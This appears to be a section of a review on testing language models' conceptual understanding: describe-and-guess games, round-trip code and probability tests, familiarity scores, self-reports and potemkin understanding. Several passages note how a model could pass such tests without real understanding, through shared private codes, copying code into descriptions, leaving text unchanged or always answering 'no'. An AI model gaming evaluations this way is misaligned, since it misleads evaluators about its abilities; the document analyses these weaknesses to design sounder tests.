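In cross-play, another model or a person reads the description. Suppose models A and B both score 100% in self-play on PhysiCo's 52 physics concepts, but A has the names "fission" and "fusion" the wrong way round. When A describes fission, B answers "fusion", and when A describes fusion, B answers "fission". The same two errors occur when B describes and A guesses, so each pairing gets 50 of 52 concepts right, or 96.2%. The 3.8-point drop from self-play shows that the models disagree, and the results for each concept show where. The tester still needs an outside source, such as a textbook, to find out which model is wrong.

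Other patterns point to other causes, so it helps to run all four pairings.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both models do well alone but badly together | They use words or examples differently, or one has concepts mixed up |
| Both guessers do badly with A's descriptions | A describes badly |
| A guesses badly from both models' descriptions | A is a weak guesser |
| All four pairings do well | The descriptions work as ordinary language, but may contain errors that both models share |

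The last row matters because developers train their models on much the same text. Two models that both learned the false account of how air flows over a wing will recognise the Bernoulli effect from each other's descriptions, and so will many people. Cross-play doesn't remove telltale words either, since another model can recognise gravity from a falling apple as easily as the describer can.

### People guessing from models' descriptions

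Candussio and colleagues combined forbidden words with new guessers. They copied 194 cards, each with five forbidden words, from an Italian edition of Taboo. Two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, then described the targets in at most 30 words. gpt-oss-20b can reason before answering.

They enforced the ban in several ways. The simplest was to list the forbidden words in the prompt. They also used software that blocks forbidden words and related words, either by ruling them out before the description begins or by backtracking whenever the model writes one. On Gemma only, they also tried leaving the ban out of the prompt and suppressing the patterns of internal activity most closely linked to the forbidden words. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that followed the rules, which also banned the target word.

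| Method | Gemma | gpt-oss with reasoning | gpt-oss without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0 | 34.0 | 24.7 |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2 | 97.4 | 72.2 |
| Blocking in advance | 98.5 | 92.3 | 82.5 |
| Blocking while writing | 96.4 | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| Suppressing internal activity | 55.7 | not tested | not tested |

The first row suggests that ordinary describe-and-guess tests may be too easy. When the models could write freely, between 63% and 70% of their short descriptions contained a forbidden word or a close relative of one, and the makers of Taboo consider such clues too easy.

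Blocking has side effects. The prompt did not tell the models to avoid the target word itself, and when the software blocked the other words, gpt-oss without reasoning used the target in 17.5% of descriptions. One card forbade the Italian exclamation "per la miseria", so blocking in advance also removed "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"), along with more than 2,000 other words and word fragments.

Eight people then tried to guess the targets from the models' descriptions, and succeeded 30.8% of the time. They did best when the software had blocked the forbidden words (24 of 63 guesses correct, or 38.1%) and worst when the ban was only in the prompt (15 of 64, or 23.4%). Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking leads a model to paraphrase more precisely, while a prompt makes it overly cautious. With so few guesses, though, the difference may be due to chance.

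The difference between the models and human describers is much larger. On other cards from the same game, people guessed 85% of the words from descriptions that other people had carefully written, and 95% from spontaneous ones. Since people did the guessing in both cases, the difference must come mainly from the models' descriptions. Both models are small, however, and wrote in Italian, so larger models may well do better.

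Some descriptions were wrong. Gemma described semolina as a small, hard bump on the skin and, under another method, as a salty drop of liquid, like a tear. The two descriptions have nothing in common, so they look more like improvised errors than a fixed false belief about semolina, although the software interfered with Gemma's writing both times. gpt-oss made a subtler mistake when it described "carpenter" as the art of transforming wood, which fits carpentry but not a carpenter.

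The models were also tested as guessers, but these results are harder to interpret. The researchers didn't have the models write an answer, but checked whether the beginning of the target word was among the ten word fragments each model ranked as most likely to follow the description. With the ban in the prompt and Gemma as the guesser, it was in the top ten for 11.3% of Gemma's own descriptions and 16.5% of those that gpt-oss wrote with reasoning. With gpt-oss as the guesser, the figures were 3.6% for Gemma's descriptions and 1.5% for its own.

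Candussio and colleagues conclude that models are weak guessers, but this measure probably understates their ability. Neither model ranked the right fragment first on more than one of the 194 cards under any method, even without a ban, whereas the older LLaMA2-13B named 74% of concepts from human descriptions in Xu and colleagues' experiment. A model may begin its reply with "The" or a formatting mark instead of the answer, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason before it answers. The scores are still useful for comparing descriptions read by the same guesser, and they show no benefit from familiar wording. The advantage for a model's own text is ½ [(11.3 + 1.5) − (16.5 + 3.6)], or about −4 points.

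### Models guessing from people's clues

*Do You Get the Hint?* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2025) tested the reverse pairing with the board game Concept. The clue-giver can't write and can only place coloured markers on a board of 118 icons. To convey the Eiffel Tower, a player might mark "building" and "metal" in one colour, and "country", "flag", "blue", "white" and "red" in another. The guesser has to work out how the clues fit together, because the flag's colours describe France, not the tower.

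The researchers collected 1,103 English rounds from an online gaming site, converted the icons to words and gave them to seven models from 2024 and 2025. With the final clues and up to ten guesses, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, found 35% of the concepts, while people had found 92%.

The gap between people and models is smaller than it looks. People had unlimited guesses, and solved only 63% of the rounds within ten. The scoring also required an exact match, so a model got no credit for a synonym. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model in the study that reasons before answering, was limited to 1,000 word fragments of reasoning and sometimes ran out before it reached an answer.

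A second version followed the original games more closely. The models received the clues in the order in which people had given them, along with the human players' wrong guesses, and had as many guesses as the people. They did worse, and the best, DeepSeek V3, scored 31%. Models often repeated answers that the prompt listed as wrong, and sometimes named things that weren't buildings when the main clue was "building". But in rounds that both people and a model solved, the model generally needed fewer guesses. The models seem to have either seen the answer quickly or got stuck on a wrong idea.

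Results were worse in other languages. People solved about 94% of the rounds in French, Dutch and Spanish, while the best models solved 21% in French, 24% in Dutch and 31% in Spanish.

In the game Concept, the clues are a few icons chosen by a stranger, so almost no familiar wording remains. This makes a correct guess more impressive than in self-play, but a wrong guess is only weak evidence that the model doesn't understand the concept. A model that fails to guess the Eiffel Tower from icons for a metal building and a French flag can probably still describe the tower well. Gevers and Daelemans did not ask models to give the clues, for a similar reason. Bad clues could mean that the model doesn't know the concept, or only that it can't combine icons usefully.

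### Describing code and rebuilding it

In every version so far, a guesser can still name the concept from an incomplete description. Code is a stricter test, because a program rebuilt from an incomplete description often doesn't work.

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, tested models with a round trip, in which a model turns code into a description and back. They showed a model a piece of code within its file and asked for a description of at most 128 characters. They then replaced the code with the description and asked the same model to write the missing code. Finally, they ran the program's own tests. The new code counts as correct if it passes all of them, even if it looks quite different from the original.

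For a piece of code *x*, the score is

RTC(*x*) = E_{*y* ~ *M*(*x*)} [ E_{*x̂* ~ *M*⁻¹(*y*)} [ sim(*x̂*, *x*) ] ]

*M* is the model when it describes the code, and *M*⁻¹ is the model when it rebuilds the code from the description. The description is *y*, the rebuilt code is *x̂*, and sim is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. Each E is an average over the outputs the model might produce. The researchers estimated these averages from three descriptions of each piece of code, with one attempt to rebuild the code from each description.

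In one example, a function lists items unless they have appeared recently. The missing code checks whether the list of recent items is full and, if so, lowers the count for the oldest one. Gemini Pro's first description left out the check, its second included it, and its third was wrong. Only the code from the second description passed the tests, so the score was 1/3. In a multiple-choice test, the first description would probably have been enough to identify the function.

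A model can sometimes rebuild the code without reading the description, because the rest of the file makes it obvious what is missing. To measure this, the researchers replaced the description with an uninformative comment, *ε*, which just said "TODO: Implement." They call the improvement over this baseline the forward lift:

*L*(*x*) = RTC(*x*) − E_{*x̂* ~ *M*⁻¹(*ε*)} [ sim(*x̂*, *x*) ]

The table gives results, in percent, for five of the seven models tested on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. In the ordinary test, the model writes code from a description written by a person. The baseline is the round-trip score minus the lift.

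| Model | Ordinary test | Round trip | Baseline without a description | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | 8.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3 | 31.7 | 11.0 | 20.7 |
| Gemini v1 Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 9.8 | 30.4 |

PaLM 2-S did no better with its own descriptions than without them. Gemini Nano 2 got most of its score from the surrounding code, while DeepSeekCoder got most of its from the descriptions. The equivalent baseline for a describe-and-guess test is the guesser's score when it sees only the options.

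Across the seven models, the correlation between round-trip and ordinary scores was 0.96, and it was the same on ARCADE, a set of data-science problems. The round trip therefore ranks models much as the human-written problems do, but nobody has to write descriptions. Three PaLM 2 models with the same number of parameters also followed the pattern, so size alone doesn't explain the correlation. But both tests end with the model writing code, so the correlation may mostly reflect that skill and is weaker evidence of how well the models describe code.

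Tests can also be too easy to pass. Allamanis and colleagues collected pieces of code from real projects and found that they could delete about 40% of them without changing any test result. They discarded those pieces because any replacement might have passed. On the remaining 5,961 pieces, from 58 projects, the average lift was 7.0 points for Gemini Nano 2 and 21.5 for Gemini Pro. Scores varied widely between projects.

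They used the same model for both steps because, they argue, a model that programs well could otherwise be blamed for failures caused by another model's bad descriptions. This is a problem when only one mixed pair is tested, but testing all four pairings of two models would show which model was at fault.

The round trip catches many vague and incomplete descriptions, and it needs no human grader. Private codes remain possible because the tests check only the rebuilt code, not the description. A model could describe code that sorts a list from high to low as sorting it from low to high, make the opposite mistake when rebuilding it, and still pass. A model could also pass by copying the code into the description. The 128-character limit makes this harder, but the pieces of code from real projects were 32 to 384 characters long, so the shortest would fit. Allamanis and colleagues consider copying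 unlikely unless developers train a model to maximise this score.

Hong, Yu and You (2025), in *ConsistencyChecker*, chained three round trips to see whether small errors add up. Models translated a paragraph into another language and back, or rewrote a program and then undid the change. For programs, the researchers ran the first and last versions on the same 20 inputs and compared the outputs. For translation, their scores correlated at above 0.7 with the rankings from WMT 2024, a translation contest. However, a model that left the text unchanged at every step would get a perfect score, so a tester also has to check that the model did each translation or rewrite.

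*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) set a stricter test, requiring models to run code forwards and then work backwards to recover the exact input. Models could not do this consistently, even after further training or when prompted to check their own reasoning.

### Turning numbers into words and back

A round trip through code either passes or fails, but with numbers a tester can also measure how far off a wrong answer is. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models a probability from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, such as "likely". In a separate query, they asked the same model which number that phrase stood for. If a model turned 80 into "very likely" and "very likely" into 90, the error was 10. Each model made 150 round trips, starting from 26 different numbers.

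A model that ignored the question and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25, so 25 is a better benchmark than the error of about 33 expected if both numbers were random. A perfect score of 0 isn't realistic, because most models use only a limited set of phrases. If a model returns *k* evenly spaced numbers, each covers a stretch of 100/*k* points. The average distance from the middle of that stretch is a quarter of its length, so the average error can't be lower than about 25/*k*.

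The researchers also tested whether each model's answers were related to the starting numbers. For each model, they shuffled the 150 returned numbers 5,000 times and recalculated the average error against the starting numbers each time. Shuffling preserves a model's habits, such as answering 50 too often, but breaks any link between its answers and the starting numbers. If many of the shuffled sets score as well as the real one, the real score could easily be due to chance.

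| Model | Average error | Lowest possible error (25/*k*) | Shuffles that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 | under 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 1.7 | under 0.01% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 1.8 | under 0.01% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | 2.5 | under 0.01% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 | 3.1 | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 2.1 | 0.9% |

GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral 7B have almost the same average error, and both did worse than a model that always answers 50. Yet the shuffling test shows a clear link between question and answer for GPT-5.4 nano and none for Mistral 7B. The results can differ because the test compares each model's error with the error produced by shuffling that model's own answers. If a model's answers are spread widely over the scale, shuffling them produces very large errors, so an error of 26.8 can be much better than chance for that model.

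The result for Llama 3 8B is borderline. With 19 models, some would look better than chance by luck, so the researchers required a percentage below 0.26%, which is 5% divided by 19. Llama 3 8B missed that threshold but passed a less strict correction. The percentages may also be too low in general, because each starting number appeared at least five times and a model tends to answer the same question similarly. The 150 trials therefore provide less independent evidence than the shuffling test assumes.

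Because the study recorded the intermediate phrase, it could also show which step had failed. GPT-5.4 nano chose its phrases fairly consistently, and most of its error came from turning them back into numbers. In another part of the study, where models had to explain their answers, GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale and once gave "impossible" a probability of 90%.

The same shuffling test would work for describe-and-guess tests with free answers. A guesser that answered "force" to half the descriptions in a set about mechanics would be right fairly often, and shuffling would show how much of its score came from that habit.

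Shuffling can't detect a private code. For example, a model that used "likely" for 20 and "unlikely" for 80 in both directions would have a very small error. To check for this, Petridis and colleagues asked the models what number each of 11 common expressions stood for and compared the answers with a summary of 20 studies of people. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%.

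## Comparison with direct questions

A describe-and-guess test needs two conversations, careful masking and often a list of wrong options. Asking the model directly needs only one prompt, so the longer procedure is worth using only if it reveals something a direct question doesn't.

### Two kinds of direct question

A tester can ask a model about its own knowledge ("Do you know what nuclear fission is?") or about fission itself ("Does fission split nuclei or join them?").

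Asking a model whether it knows a concept requires only the concept's name, but the answer reveals little about what the model believes. A model that has swapped the meanings of fission and fusion would still answer "yes" for both. A model could also answer "yes" for fission without recalling anything about it, because the term is common in its training text.

A factual question takes more work, since someone who knows the subject has to write it and supply the right answer. That answer comes from outside the model, so it exposes the swap at once. But a quiz tests only the facts in its questions. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, point out that a model may recognise something through one fact and still fail a question about another. To test how well models recognise people and software, they asked for anything the model knew about a name and required at least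 one specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the question.

A model can also pass a quiz from memory if the questions and answers were in its training text. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) criticise fixed quizzes for this reason in *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* Rewording the questions makes it harder for a model to repeat a stored answer, but a model that remembers a single sentence, such as "fission splits heavy nuclei", can use it to answer dozens of differently worded questions.

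### How Self-Familiarity works

Luo and colleagues compared a describe-and-guess test with a direct question about the same concepts. Their method, Self-Familiarity, is meant to stop a model before it makes something up. It scores the model's familiarity with the concepts in a user's request and blocks the answer if the score is too low.

1. **Extraction.** GPT-3.5 picks out the specialised names in the request. A program joins fragments that belong together, such as "2023", "United States" and "debt-ceiling crisis", and drops any that are among the 10,000 most common words in Wiktionary, an online dictionary.
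2. **Explanation.** The model under test explains each concept in one short paragraph. It always takes the most probable next word fragment, so the same prompt gives the same explanation every time.
3. **Masking.** The program replaces the concept's own words with three dots. Synonyms and related names stay in, so the masking is lighter than PhysiCo's.
4. **Guessing.** The model receives the masked explanation and the question of what it is related to. It has no list of options, whereas PhysiCo's game offered four.
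5. **Scoring.** The familiarity score is the probability of the best answer that contains the original name.

The last step uses constrained beam search. Ordinary beam search builds several answers in parallel, extending them all at each step and keeping only the most probable, here 30. The constrained version searches only for answers that include the concept's name, here within 15 word fragments. If the best answer had three fragments with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, its score would be their product, about 0.65.

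The model never has to produce the name by itself, and the score measures how close it came to doing so. Synonyms can still lower the score. If the model gives "gravitational attraction" a probability of 0.6, at most 0.4 is left for all the answers that contain "gravity".

When a request contains several concepts, the program takes a weighted average of their scores. The concept with the rarest words counts most, and each of the others counts half as much as the one before it. A rare concept with a score of 0.1 and a more common one with 0.7 would give (2 × 0.1 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.3. The cut-off for blocking an answer comes from the model's scores on 192 widely known concepts.

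One example is Beyfortus, a drug that protects babies from a respiratory virus and was newly approved at the time. Vicuna, one of the models tested, made up a description of it. When Vicuna then read its own description with the name masked, it had little chance of identifying the drug, because nothing in its training linked the invented details to the name. After a search engine supplied the facts, Vicuna answered correctly.

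### Real and invented concepts

To test the method, Luo and colleagues built a dataset called Concept-7. It has 180 test concepts, of which 106 are real and come from medicine, finance, music, art, law, physics and history. The other 74 are invented but modelled on real ones. GPT-3.5 wrote three questions about each concept, and the researchers discarded any that did not mention the concept, which left 515 of the 540.

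The researchers then needed to know which concepts each model was actually familiar with. They counted invented concepts as unfamiliar to every model. For real concepts, GPT-4 compared the model's explanation with a reference explanation and rated the model's familiarity from 1 to 9. Ratings above 5 counted as familiar, and the researchers manually reviewed concepts rated exactly 5. For Vicuna, they also collected ratings from three paid online workers per concept.

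The direct question, to be answered "yes or no", was whether the model was familiar with all the medical (or legal, and so on) concepts in the request. A higher probability of "yes" gave a higher familiarity score.

The researchers compared the methods mainly by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen familiar concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. For example, if three familiar concepts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the familiar concept scores higher in five of the six pairs. The AUC is then 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so a model that answers "yes" too readily can still do well if it gives "yes" a higher probability for familiar concepts.

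The table gives the AUC for whole requests and for a second experiment, in which the researchers asked about one concept at a time. All labels are from GPT-4 except those in the last row.

| Model | Requests: Self-Familiarity | Requests: direct question | Single concepts: Self-Familiarity | Single concepts: direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0.927 | 0.809 | 0.966 | 0.902 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.926 | 0.511 | 0.968 | 0.564 |
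| MPT 7B | 0.921 | 0.638 | 0.935 | 0.568 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.918 | 0.520 | 0.905 | 0.783 |
| Vicuna 13B, human labels | 0.892 | 0.766 | 0.920 | 0.895 |

Self-Familiarity classified whole requests about equally well with all four models, while the direct question was close to useless with Falcon and Alpaca. Only a third of the requests were familiar to Falcon, but the direct question classified nearly all the requests as familiar once the researchers applied the cut-off.

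Part of the difference comes from the wording of the question. It may be harder for a model to answer whether it knows every medical concept in a sentence than whether it knows one. When asked about single concepts, the direct question scored much closer to Self-Familiarity on Vicuna, the largest of the four models. With human labels, the gap was only 0.025, which could easily be due to chance with 180 concepts. The evidence that Self-Familiarity beats direct questions is therefore strong for the weaker models but limited for the best one. All four are small models from 2023. The researchers left out models available only through a company's online interface because the method needs access to a model's probabilities.

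The invented concepts also strongly influence the results. Two rival methods classified every concept as familiar to Vicuna and were right 47.8% of the time, so 86 of the 180 concepts must have been familiar. Of the 94 unfamiliar ones, 74 were invented. A method that always scored invented concepts below familiar ones, and ranked the other 20 randomly against the familiar ones, would have an AUC of 74/94 + ½ × 20/94, or about 0.89, which is close to the direct question's 0.902. To reach 0.966, Self-Familiarity must also have scored familiar concepts above unfamiliar real ones at least 84% of the time, so it did more than detect invented names.

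However, the labels may favour Self-Familiarity. GPT-4 and the online workers rated an explanation written by the model, and Self-Familiarity also starts from one. If both used the same text, an explanation that happened to be bad would lower both the label and the Self-Familiarity score, but would not affect the answer to the direct question.

A simpler method, which has the model answer ten times and measures how similar the answers are, also did well. It assumes that answers vary more when the model invents them than when it knows them. With single concepts, its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.92, and it beat the direct question on all four models. Self-Familiarity had the higher AUC in every case, but another version of the sampling method correlated slightly better with the human ratings of whole requests (0.543 against 0.526).

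### Models' reports of what they know

More recent models are better than Falcon at reporting what they know, but their reports are still unreliable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked several models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether they knew the answers. The table shows how often three commercial models answered yes, split by whether they got the trivia question right. These shares are calculated from the error rates the researchers report.

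| Model | Correct answers | Said it knew, when right | Said it knew, when wrong | Reports that matched the result | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 95.3% | 76.8% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 97.0% | 88.4% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 84.4% | 52.5% | 81.9% | 0.95 |

The share of matching reports was high, but for all three models it was lower than the share of correct answers. The models' reports would therefore have matched more often if they had always said "yes", since a "yes" matches whenever the answer is correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to underestimate its knowledge. When it said it did not know, it still answered correctly 82% of the time.

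Park and colleagues therefore use a measure that a general habit of saying "yes" does not inflate:

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*h*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*)

Here *h* is how often the model says it knows when it is right, *f* is how often it says so when it is wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on the bell curve. If the reports carry no information, *h* equals *f* and *d*′ is 0. The researchers treat 1 as moderate and 2.5 as nearly perfect. Gemini 3 Flash had the most matching reports but the lowest *d*′.

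They also showed that training can improve the reports. They made many slightly altered copies of a model and moved its parameters towards the copies whose reports best matched their own answers. This raised *d*′ from 0.29 to 1.02 for Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model that gave far fewer correct answers than the commercial models.

Other tests had similar results. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), 20 models scored between 50% and 75% on items about the limits of their knowledge, and none could reliably tell what it knew from what it did not. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models attempt very hard exam questions and then say whether they knew how to solve them. Most scored well below people on self-awareness, the category that includes this task. However, the task is scored by how often a model's report matches its result, so on such hard questions a model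 could do well by always saying "no".

Li and Shi investigated what such reports are based on. They showed models pairs of names, such as those of people or software, and asked which name each model recognised better. They used these choices to rank the names for each model. The combined ranking agreed well with how many of 36 models could state a specific fact about each name (a rank correlation of about 0.83). But among the names a model demonstrably knew, its ranking had almost no relation to its own record on those names. It instead followed how widely known each name was among models in general (a correlation of about 0.6). When a model is asked whether it knows gravity, its answer may likewise reflect how famous gravity is.

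The wording of a question matters most when the concept does not exist. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones, and checked that none appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six small open models treated the term as real 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. On a set of about a thousand invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash did so 41.6% of the time when asked for the meaning and 6.3% when asked whether the term existed.

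A request to describe a concept presupposes that it exists, just as a question about its meaning does. A model may therefore confidently describe something that it would have said doesn't exist if asked. For rare or doubtful concepts, asking the model directly whether the concept exists is a useful extra check. A "no" is not conclusive, because the models that rejected the most invented concepts also tended to reject more real ones.

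A model can also recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, gave four Polish language models the names of famous, obscure and invented athletes and measured how concentrated the models' internal activity was. This measure separated famous from invented names with an AUC of at least 0.94 in all four models. When the models had to describe each athlete correctly in all five attempts, however, the smallest model succeeded for none of the 42 famous athletes and the largest for 19. The models often identified the person and then added made-up achievements, such as a world title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The grading was strict and counted some cut-off answers as wrong. By a more lenient standard, the smallest model got 6 athletes right and the largest 33.

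The models admitted ignorance in only two of 2,520 answers, although their internal activity clearly distinguished known names from unknown ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case study that may help explain this. In the model studied, the mechanism that decides whether a name is known appeared to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. If other models work this way, a model can answer that it knows a name and still describe it wrongly, without contradiction.

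### Quizzes that a model writes for itself

Factual questions are better than reports at catching errors, but someone has to write them. In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) tried to avoid this work by having the model write its own questions. They took 20 topics from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, and tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

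The model first explains a topic in detail. It then writes multiple-choice questions based only on the explanation, each with an answer key, and rewords every question three times, for a total of 20 per topic. Finally, it answers them without seeing the explanation. The questions about models' own stories in *The Generative AI Paradox* were easier in this respect, because the model could see the story while answering.

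In one example, GPT-4o explained graph theory, the mathematics of networks, and wrote a question with ten options, five of them correct. It later chose exactly those five. One of these options was that the field includes complete graphs, in which every pair of points is connected. The explanation printed with the question does not mention complete graphs, so GPT-4o had evidently drawn on other knowledge despite its instructions.

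The answer key in this example is right, but nobody checked the keys in general, so a model that has swapped fission and fusion could put the error in its key and still get full marks. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro accept this because they want to measure whether a model's knowledge is consistent, even if the explanation or the questions contain errors. They argue that a high score shows robust internal knowledge because the explanation, questions and answers all come from the same source. But, as in self-play, an error repeated in all three goes undetected.

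An answer marked wrong is also ambiguous, since the answer key may be wrong. The models scored lower on their own questions than on MMLU-Pro, which the researchers take as evidence that models explain concepts better than they understand them. Faulty answer keys could account for some of the difference, and so could the format, because each MMLU-Pro question has one right answer while the models' own questions can have several.

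The researchers also measured how often a model chose the same options when they reworded a question. Average scores ranged from 0.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 1 means the model always chose the same options. The paper gives 0 as the lowest possible score, but by its formula a model that answered all four versions of a question differently would score 0.25.

The main result is a correlation of *r* = 0.361 between scores on the self-written quizzes and scores on MMLU-Pro. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro described this correlation as strong in the abstract of the first version, from January 2025, but as moderate in its results section. They changed the abstract to "moderately" in another version. Squaring *r* gives 0.13, so differences in one score account for only 13% of the variation in the other.

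Even this figure does not show that the method can rank models, which is the use the paper proposes. The reported *p*-value of 0.00315 fits a sample of 65, or five models times the 13 subjects in the paper's chart of results, which suggests that each data point is one model's result in one subject. If law is hard in both tests and psychology is easy in both, that can produce a positive correlation even if the self-written quizzes rank the five models in the wrong order in every subject.

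### Quizzes drawn from a game

CK-Arena, the benchmark by Xu, Deng and colleagues, takes its quiz questions from a party game called Undercover. Of the six models that play, four receive one word, such as "football", and two receive a related word, such as "basketball". No model is told which word the others have. The models take turns describing their word, then vote out the player that seems to have the less common one. A model that has "basketball" and guesses that the others have "football" might say that two teams play this sport, which is true of both.

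The researchers turned the descriptions from 500 games into 5,733 questions of three types. In the first, a model reads a description and decides which of two related words it fits. This is a describe-and-guess test in which the wrong option is close to the right one and the model usually did not write the description. In the second, the model knows one word and must infer its counterpart from an opponent's description. In the third, it must find the one statement out of four that does not describe a given word.

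The answer key records which word the player had, so it does not depend on what the describer believes. For the first two types, the researchers also removed statements that poorly matched the word. Two other language models rated the statements, and people reviewed the ratings and changed 3.1% of them. A shared misconception could still get through this process, but a description of football as a game played with a racket probably would not.

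The share of games a model won correlated strongly with its quiz results. The paper's introduction gives a rank correlation of 0.89, and the results section gives an average of 0.87. Xu, Deng and colleagues conclude that the game measures real conceptual understanding. They support this with an experiment in which Qwen2.5-72B had to follow a fixed strategy, such as always being vague. Its win rate fell from 59% to between 47% and 53%, so a single fixed strategy is not enough to win.

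The correlation is based on very few models, apparently GPT-5 and three open ones. With four models, the rank correlation is 1 if a quiz orders them exactly as the game does, and 0.8 if it swaps two neighbours. An average of 0.87 would result if one type of question gave the same order as the game and the other two each swapped two neighbours. A random order has a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six.

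CK-Arena's figure of 0.89 comes from comparing the game with questions made from the game. Explain-Query-Test's figure of 0.361 comes from comparing the self-written quiz with an independent exam, which is a harder standard to meet. The two figures therefore don't show that the game is a much better test than the quiz.

### When the two tests disagree

A describe-and-guess test and a factual quiz have different weaknesses, so a tester learns more from using both. Extending the earlier Bayes' rule calculation shows how much more. As before, suppose that models pass the describe-and-guess test 98% of the time if they understand the concept and 90% of the time if they don't. Suppose also that they pass a quiz with an outside answer key 95% of the time if they understand the concept and 40% if they don't. All these numbers are invented. The last column gives the probability that the model understands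 the concept, for an observer who started at 50%.

| Describe-and-guess | Factual quiz | Likeliest explanations | Probability of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The model understands the concept, or has memorised both a standard description and the facts in the quiz | 72% |
| Pass | Fail | The model recognises the concept but has false beliefs about it, or the quiz asks about an obscure detail or has a faulty key | 8% |
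| Fail | Pass | The description is too vague, the masking removed too much, or the model knows the facts but can't get from the description to the name | 32% |
| Fail | Fail | The concept is rare or invented and the model improvised, or the model doesn't know it | 2% |

The calculation assumes that the two results are independent, given whether the model understands the concept. In practice, the same stock sentences can help a model pass both tests, so the probability that a model passing both understands the concept is somewhat below 72%.

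One would expect a model that has swapped fission and fusion, or that repeats the false account of how air flows over a wing, to pass the recognition test but fail the quiz. The Polish models' answers about famous athletes suggest a milder and probably more common case, in which the model identifies the right person or concept but adds false details. Most guessers would still recognise Lewandowski from a description that included an invented world title. Before attributing a failed quiz to the model, the tester should check the answer key and ask about more than one fact.

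The 32% probability that a model understands the concept if it fails to guess it but passes the quiz depends heavily on how well the tester masked the text. If over-masking and ambiguous descriptions made a model with full understanding fail to guess 10% of the time instead of 2%, the probability would be 70%.

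## Whether a model agrees with its own examples

A model can name a concept from a description without deciding whether something is an instance of it. Someone who understands what a haiku is should also be able to tell a haiku from a poem that is almost one, write a new one and repair one with missing words. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks like these in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* and found that the models often failed after defining the concept correctly. They call such failures potemkins, after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

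In the opening example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ends in "out", it chooses "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it seems to recognise that they don't. The researchers argue that no person would give this combination of answers.

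### Why exams work for people

An exam covers only a tiny part of what someone could know about a concept, yet teachers trust the result. Mancoridis and colleagues explain why with a simple formal framework. Let *X* be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

*f*: *X* → {0, 1}

with the value 1 for texts that someone with that interpretation would call valid, and 0 for the rest. One interpretation, *f*₀, is correct. The interpretations that people might have form a set *F*ₕ, and those that language models might have form a set *F*ₗ. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that

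if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*₀

So a person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have the correct interpretation.

Suppose people misunderstood haiku in only two ways. Some thought the middle line had eight syllables instead of seven, and others accepted any three-line poem. Asking whether a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku would then be a keystone question, because both groups would say yes and only someone who understood the concept would say no.

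Suppose a model accepts a poem as a haiku only if it has the right syllables and is about nature. The model also rejects the poem with the eight-syllable line, so it passes, but it would wrongly reject a haiku about a bus stop. Its interpretation agrees with *f*₀ on the keystone and differs elsewhere, which is how the paper defines potemkin understanding.

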